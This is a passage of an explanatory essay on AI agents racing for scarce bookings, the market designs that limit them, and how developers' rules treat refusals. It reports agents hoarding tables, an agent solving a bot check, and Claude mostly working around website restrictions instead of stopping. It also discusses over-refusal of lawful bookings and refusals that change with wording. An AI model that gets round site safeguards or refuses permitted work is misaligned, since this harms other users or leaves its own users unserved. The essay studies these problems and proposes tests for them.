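Cancellation fees discourage an agent from making spare bookings for an ordinary user. In the earlier example, the third table for a group of friends had a one-in-ten chance of being the right one, so holding it was worth $3. A $5 fee has an expected cost of $4.50, which is more than $3, so the agent should not book that table. The second table had a one-in-five chance and was worth $6, so only a fee above $7.50 would deter the agent from booking it.

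A cancellation fee has to apply soon after the booking, or an agent will cancel just before it takes effect. But an early fee charges a parent whose child falls ill the same amount as a hoarder, and people who work unpredictable shifts will pay it most often.

Professional scalpers can treat fees as a business expense. A scalper who books ten tables, sells eight at $125 each and cancels the other two at $20 each takes in $1,000 and pays $40 in fees. Hakimov and colleagues similarly conclude that when appointments are allocated first come, first served, deposits and cancellation fees raise the scalper's price and make scalping unprofitable in some cases, but scalping survives when demand is high enough.

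### Priority for locals and past losers

Giving locals priority reduces competition from agents whose users live elsewhere. An agent can't change where its user lives, but users can give a friend's address, so the seller has to ask for proof of residence. Outsiders have less chance of getting a place, including those who have no comparable park or pool nearby.

Hakimov and colleagues suggest helping people who keep losing by giving each applicant one lottery ticket for every draw they have waited through. Someone entering for the fifth time would then have roughly five times a newcomer's chance. This rewards repeated entry, which agents make easy. A user might tell an agent to enter every campsite draw from January, just to build up tickets for a weekend in August.

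People already do something similar without agents. Hakimov and colleagues describe the waiting list for rental flats in Stockholm, where waits have reached 20 years and parents sign up newborn babies. A park could discourage this by making losses expire after a year and cancelling them when someone wins but declines. It would also need to verify identities, since otherwise a scalper could keep a stock of accounts that had each lost fifty times.

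### Day passes in British Columbia

In September 2026, BC Parks, which runs British Columbia's provincial parks, changed its booking system for day passes to reduce interference from bots (Marsh, *BC Parks updates day-use reservation system to prevent bots*, 2026). The passes limit crowding at four popular parks in peak season. Since 22 September, visitors have had to create an account and confirm their email address before they can book, according to the province's announcement (Rossland Telegraph, *Updating BC Parks day-use pass reservation service*, 2026). The province encourages them to use an account linked to their BC Services Card, a government identity card, but an email address and a password are enough.

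The passes are still released at 7 a.m., two days before the visit, to whoever books first. The province says the email step verifies identity, but it only shows that someone has access to an inbox, and one person can have several. One commenter quoted in Daily Hive's *Visitors upset by BC Parks plans for updated day pass system* expected to keep racing bots at 7 a.m., with the bots now using "verified" accounts.

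The change doesn't affect a hiker who plans to visit the park and has an agent book one pass through the hiker's own account a second after seven. That hiker still gets ahead of people who book by hand.

No results have been published yet. The autumn would have been a poor test because passes were due to end on 12 October at Garibaldi and 25 October at Joffre Lakes. Next summer will be a better test, and BC Parks could then compare sell-out times and no-shows with those of earlier summers.

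It could also hold a draw without changing its schedule much. Visitors would apply three days before their trip and learn the result by 7 a.m. the next day. Requiring the BC Services Card would make it hard to enter twice, but the parks would need another check for tourists. Some people would also need to apply by telephone. One commenter complained that the system already shuts out anyone who can't use a computer.

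### Driving tests in Britain

Learner drivers in Britain often wait months for a practical test, so an early appointment is valuable. *Twenty one-week driving test backlog locks NEETs out of a job*, from the Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank, reports that one in six job vacancies requires a driving licence, as do one in three care jobs. (NEETs are young people not in education, employment or training.) More than 64,500 test appointments went unused in a year, equal to about 3% of the tests that examiners carry out annually, according to the Leamington Observer's *More Than 64,500 Driving Test Appointments Missed*.

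The government announced in November 2025 that only learners would be able to book driving tests, which would exclude instructors as well as resellers. It also said it would limit how often learners could move a booking. Jervis reports in *New driving test changes arrive to battle the backlog* that since 9 June 2026, learners have been able to move a test only to the three centres nearest to the original one. Before that, someone could book a test at a quiet, distant centre and later move it to a busy city.

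The new rule makes distant appointments less useful to resellers and to hoarders who want any booking they can get. It also hurts learners who move to another city while they wait. An agent can adapt by booking near its user's home and then watching local centres for cancellations. Official guidance covers when to search for earlier tests, according to *Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency* (2013), the regularly updated home page of the agency that runs them. An agent can follow that advice every minute, much more often than a person, who may do so once a day.

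Waiting times for driving tests had fallen below 20 weeks by October 2026. In *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, Jervis attributes this to the roughly 2.16 million tests carried out over the previous year, not to the booking rules. The rules mainly affect who gets an early test, so the average wait is a poor measure of whether they work. Better measures would be the resale price of an appointment and the share of cancelled tests that someone rebooks within a second.

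A waiting list would suit driving tests better than concerts, because nearly everyone on the list eventually gets a test. Learners could register once, and the agency could offer each cancelled test to the next person on the list who lives nearby. Hakimov and colleagues warn that waiting lists leave people unsure of their date and encourage them to join before they need to. The agency could reduce early sign-ups by asking an instructor to confirm that the learner is ready, though learners who practise with their parents would need another way to show they are ready.

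### Why sellers keep first-come sales

First come, first served works well for most goods. A diner who wants a table on Tuesday can simply book it, while a draw would make them wait until the evening for a table that nobody else wanted. Draws are also awkward for groups. If four friends enter separately, one may win and three lose, and if they enter together, the seller has to find four seats side by side.

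A race also does sellers little harm. A hall that sells 5,000 tickets earns the same whether fans spend a minute or a morning trying to get them. The hall pays for the traffic on its site, but it gets its money at once, and a sell-out within minutes is good publicity. After a draw, some winners don't pay, so the hall has to draw again. Ticketmaster has another reason to keep the present system if, as the FTC alleges, it profits from brokers who resell on its marketplace.

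Auctions would raise sellers' income, but they make it obvious that the seller is charging the high price. A fan who pays a broker $200 for an $80 ticket blames the broker. If the band auctions the same ticket for $200, the fan may blame the band, which hopes to sell that fan albums and tickets for years.

A draw shows an office how many people it turned away, whereas under first come, first served it sees only the bookings it accepts. Hakimov and colleagues point out that the office can use this information to add appointments, and a band could use it to decide whether to play a second night. But the count is useful only if the entries are real, and Raye's 1.8 million sign-ups are a poor guide to how many nights the singer could sell.

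Sellers can use different methods for different goods. A restaurant could hold a draw for tables at eight on Fridays and Saturdays, then open any that were left to immediate booking. Most bookings would work as they do now, and agents would have no reason to race for the few tables in highest demand.

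## Should developers make agents refuse, and what would they refuse?

Most restaurants will probably keep taking bookings in order of arrival, so fast agents will keep their advantage. Developers could reduce it, because they influence what an agent does when its user says "Get me a table on Friday, and keep trying". For example, they can affect how often the agent checks and whether it holds a second table in case the first doesn't suit. Their published rules deal mainly with crime, deception and serious harm, and include little about choices like these.

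### What developers' documents say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. The highest are root rules, which nobody can override and which mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically harm people or break the law. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from companies that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank last and no longer apply once the context suggests that the user wants something else.

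A model that follows this ranking should refuse to open fake accounts to get past an arena's ticket limit, because the BOTS Act forbids it. It has no such reason to refuse to check for a restaurant table 200 times an hour. OpenAI also says it won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The phrase appears in a passage about manipulation and civic participation, so OpenAI probably meant something more serious than agents that take every campsite before people can click, though these do exclude people on a large scale.

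Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in details that users leave out while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A reserved table left empty on Friday could count as a side effect, but it would harm the restaurant and other diners rather than the user.

Usage policies apply to customers rather than models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both ban fraud, which should cover a broker who makes up ticket buyers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, also bans using its models to disrupt other companies' services. One person who deliberately crashes a ticket site breaks that rule, but it is hard to say who has broken it when 100,000 fans' agents crash the site together. Meta's limit of 20 calls a day for Muse has a similar gap, since a million users could still make 20 million calls a day.

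Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the problem. It sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, and says Claude should take care before helping with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it would happen anyway. A single restaurant booking would raise little concern on any of these points.

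Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests. A user who says "Hold three tables" bears much of the responsibility for that choice, but if the user says only "Make sure we have somewhere to eat", holding three tables is Claude's own decision.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) is stricter about obstacles. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that met a page barring automated visitors would have to stop and tell its user. Daws (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that Microsoft is still consulting on the draft and intends it to guide its models from 2027. Current models can behave differently. In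 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The effect of Microsoft's rule depends on what it counts as a site's rules. If every site's terms count, an agent couldn't book a single table through OpenTable without the company's authorisation, and Amazon could keep out rival shopping agents by adding a sentence to its terms. If only technical barriers count, an agent could ignore a written ban on resale. Either way, Microsoft's rule wouldn't stop 10,000 agents from constantly checking a site that sets no limit on checking.

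### The case for loyalty to the user

Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, and argue that blocking the relative blocks the patient's authority. They direct this argument at websites, but it also applies to developers. A diner is entitled to ask for a table, and a developer whose agent refuses a lawful booking overrides the diner's choice for the sake of strangers. A human assistant asked to book a table would call the restaurant without first considering whether other diners deserve it more.

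The law on people who act for others supports much of this. A human agent owes loyalty to the person who hired them and must generally follow that person's lawful instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat this law as a list of harms for software designers to prevent, instead of applying rules written for humans directly to software. They argue that efforts to align AI with human values have so far neglected the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest. An agent would have a conflict of interest if it recommended a restaurant because the restaurant had paid the agent's developer.

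A company also faces a conflict when its users compete for the same scarce goods. An estate agent who bids for one house on behalf of two buyers can't be fully loyal to both, because at least one of them will lose. A company whose agents serve 1,000 diners seeking the same 100 tables is in a similar position. It could prevent a wasteful race by slowing every agent down, but each diner would still prefer an agent that didn't slow down. At a minimum, the company should tell its users how it treats them when they compete with one another.

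*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. In ticket sales, this rule would stop agents from using invented names to exceed a limit, but not from hoarding, which is usually lawful. It also gives little guidance where the law is unclear. For example, the nurse's agent, which solves a bot check to buy two tickets, would have to guess how a court would interpret the BOTS Act.

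Refusals may also drive users away. OpenAI expects companies that build on its models to be "less competitive in an open market" if they impose overly strict rules on their users. The same is presumably true of OpenAI itself. A broker whose agent refuses can write a script or run a downloadable model that lacks the restriction. A nurse with an ordinary assistant is less likely to do either, so strict refusals could give professionals such as brokers back some of the advantage they had lost because of agents.

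### What if every user asked?

A user decides only for themselves, but a developer's decision about how its agents handle a request applies to every user who makes that request. The developer can therefore ask what would happen if its agents carried out the request for all of them.

People already reason this way about some moral questions. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked people about a fisherman considering a new, more effective hook that would wipe out the fish if many people used it. Participants found using the hook less acceptable when many other fishermen wanted it than when few did, even though one man's use would do no damage in either case. Their judgments depended on how many people wanted to use the hook, not simply on what would happen if everyone in the world did.

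Unlike a diner, who can only guess how many others want the same table, a developer can count how many of its users have asked for it. This count would partly answer an objection from Pattison and colleagues, who reject restrictions based on speculative "what if" scenarios. They want evidence of a concrete risk, but accept evidence from tests run before any harm occurs.

In a related exercise, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and say that its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer despite the few who may mean harm.

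This exercise is about differences in users' intentions, but cumulative harm can occur even when everyone's intentions are good. All 1,000 users who ask for a Friday table may just want dinner, so the exercise gives Claude no reason to hold back. But if each of their agents checks 200 times an hour, together they can overload the booking site. Anthropic does consider cumulative effects elsewhere in the constitution, where it asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because Claude talks to so many people. Anthropic could apply the same reasoning to bookings.

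"What if everyone did this?" is a more useful question about a method of booking than about a particular table. A method fails the test if people as a group end up worse off when everyone who wants to use it does. Booking one table and turning up passes, even though not everyone can eat at 4 Charles at eight on Friday. Checking every 18 seconds probably fails, since it adds traffic but no tables. Holding several tables also fails. If 300 groups want dinner in a neighbourhood with 300 tables and each group tries to hold three, the first 100 groups take all the tables and the other 200 find nothing.

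The test can also give the wrong answer about public benefits. An office might struggle if everyone who qualified made a claim, but that is no reason for an agent to refuse to help with a valid one. A developer could still train the agent to write a two-page appeal instead of a 30-page one, which would help the office and probably the claimant.

### What if only one developer holds back?

A limit that would work well if every developer adopted it may achieve little if only one does. Suppose one company serves 200 of the 1,000 diners who want the restaurant's 100 tables, and makes its agents wait until a minute after noon. The other 800 diners' agents book every table before then. The company's users get nothing, and the chance of a table rises from 10% to 12.5% for rival companies' users.

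Similarly, when someone cancels a restaurant booking, an agent that checks every ten minutes would find the free table before a rival that checks every 18 seconds only about 1.5% of the time. The slower agent's user might not notice, because an unsuccessful search looks the same whether the agent was too slow or no table came free.

Slower checking helps the booking site immediately, even if only one company adopts it. If the company's 200 agents checked every ten minutes, they would send 1,200 requests an hour instead of 40,000. Total traffic would fall by about a fifth, from 200,000 requests an hour to 161,200.

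Limits on hoarding also help even if rival developers don't adopt them. If each of the 200 users holds one table instead of three, 400 tables become available to other people. The users lose some flexibility, but each still has a table. A developer acting alone therefore has a stronger case for limiting hoarding than for slowing its agents in a race.

### Can a model tell what to refuse?

An agent can easily recognise a request to invent ticket buyers, forge a medical certificate or falsely tick a box that says "I am human", and it can refuse. A scalper is much harder to recognise, because a reseller and a fan can both ask for four tickets to the same concert.

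Suppose 100,000 people make that request and 1% of them plan to resell the tickets. A model that refuses 90% of resellers and 5% of fans would turn away 900 resellers and 4,950 fans, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. It could do better by asking users what the tickets were for, but resellers would soon learn what to say.

A broker can also divide the work among many conversations. Askell and colleagues warn that users may split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. If a broker's 1,300 accounts each ask for six tickets, no single conversation shows that one firm controls all the accounts. The company that runs the agent might detect this from shared payment cards or similar instructions. It could then close the accounts without making the model more suspicious of other users.

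Published safety tests mostly cover more obvious misconduct. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) gave agents openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, and found that leading models, which are now old, often complied even without any trick to get past their safeguards. OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent with requests in categories such as extremism, self-harm and personal data. When asked for help with non-violent illicit conduct, 82.6% of the agent's responses were not unsafe, compared with 73.9% for the company's o3 model. A request for fake ticket accounts might belong in that category, but OpenAI lists no category for scalping or queue-jumping.

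Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the wording, as in the loophole experiments by Liu and colleagues. For example, an agent might refuse to "hoard tables" but hold four tables for a user who asks it to keep all options open.

A useful test would therefore record what agents do as well as whether they refuse. Researchers could build a copy of a booking site and give each agent the Friday request in several wordings. They could log how often it checks the site, how many tables it holds, when it cancels and whether it says anything false. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the test should also include legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as buying 16 tickets for a family party with three relatives' permission.

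### Limits on a search for a Friday table

A developer can limit what an agent does without making it refuse the task. The table shows five such limits, using the example of four friends who want dinner on Friday but haven't agreed on a restaurant.

| Limit | What the agent does | What the friends give up | Effect if only one developer adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest request rate | Checks every ten minutes | Most tables that faster agents also want | Less traffic, but rivals win the race |
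| One live booking per dinner | Cancels one table before booking another | Some choice | More tables for other people |
| Prompt cancellation | Cancels spare tables once the friends decide | The chance to change their minds late | Fewer empty tables |
| Disclosure | Tells the restaurant that it is an AI agent | Tables at restaurants that refuse agents | Staff can ask about other bookings |
| No bulk buying for resale | Books dinner but won't list a spare table for sale | Any resale profit | Little, because scalpers can use other software |

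Ten minutes is an arbitrary interval. A large booking site could handle far more frequent checks, while a small campground's site might be slowed down even by less frequent ones. If a site publishes a suitable rate, the developer can use that instead. The developer can also share results among its users, so that if 200 of them want a table at the same restaurant, one check every ten minutes serves them all. It then has to decide which user to tell first about a free table, and could draw lots.

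Having agents cancel unneeded bookings promptly may be better than strictly limiting them to one booking. In the earlier example, a second table had a one-in-five chance of being the right one and was worth $6 to the friends. Suppose another group would value dinner there at $50 above its price. The friends have a four-in-five chance of not using the table. If the agent cancels half an hour before dinner and the restaurant fails to fill the table half the time, the expected loss to other diners is $20. If it cancels on Wednesday and the restaurant fails to fill the table only one time in 20, the expected loss is $2.

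The second booking then does more good than harm, even though the friends have kept someone else waiting for a few days. That changes if everyone makes a second booking, because other groups may find every table taken when they plan their evenings. An agent could reduce the problem by asking the friends to choose by Wednesday and by not making spare bookings at restaurants that are nearly full.

Disclosure matters most on the phone. The agent that called Dave Strauss at Bouchon Racine admitted it was an AI when he asked. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. By that standard, Claude wouldn't have to volunteer that the friends hold a second table elsewhere, but it couldn't deny it if Strauss asked. It also couldn't invent a dying relative to win his sympathy.

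The rule against buying for resale wouldn't affect the friends unless they tried to sell a spare table. For tickets, an agent could keep to the posted limit and refuse to list a ticket above its original price, the cap that Shearer favours. But the developer would then impose that cap even where the law allows resale at a higher price.

Developers also have to decide how firmly each limit should hold. Under OpenAI's ranking, a guideline of one table per dinner might give way as soon as a user said "Make sure we have somewhere to eat". A user-level default would hold until the user explicitly asked for a second table, and a root rule would apply whatever the user said. A default seems about right for a second table, since it prevents hoarding that nobody asked for and leaves the choice with the user. A default wouldn't be enough to prevent the use of false identities, because a scalper would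 ask for them.

Users need to know about these limits. Askell and colleagues object to Claude giving people a watered-down version of what they asked for without saying so, and to it asking unnecessary questions during simple tasks. Desai and Riedl propose explanations that let users correct or prevent an agent's actions in advance. One message at the start could address all three points: "I'll check every ten minutes and hold at most one table. Tell me if you want something different."

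Limits that suit restaurant bookings may be wrong for more urgent requests. In the clinic simulations in *Worse Together*, many agents failed urgent patients because they weren't pushy enough. A developer that trained its agents to be less pushy about restaurant tables could make that failure more common, so it would have to test them on both kinds of request.
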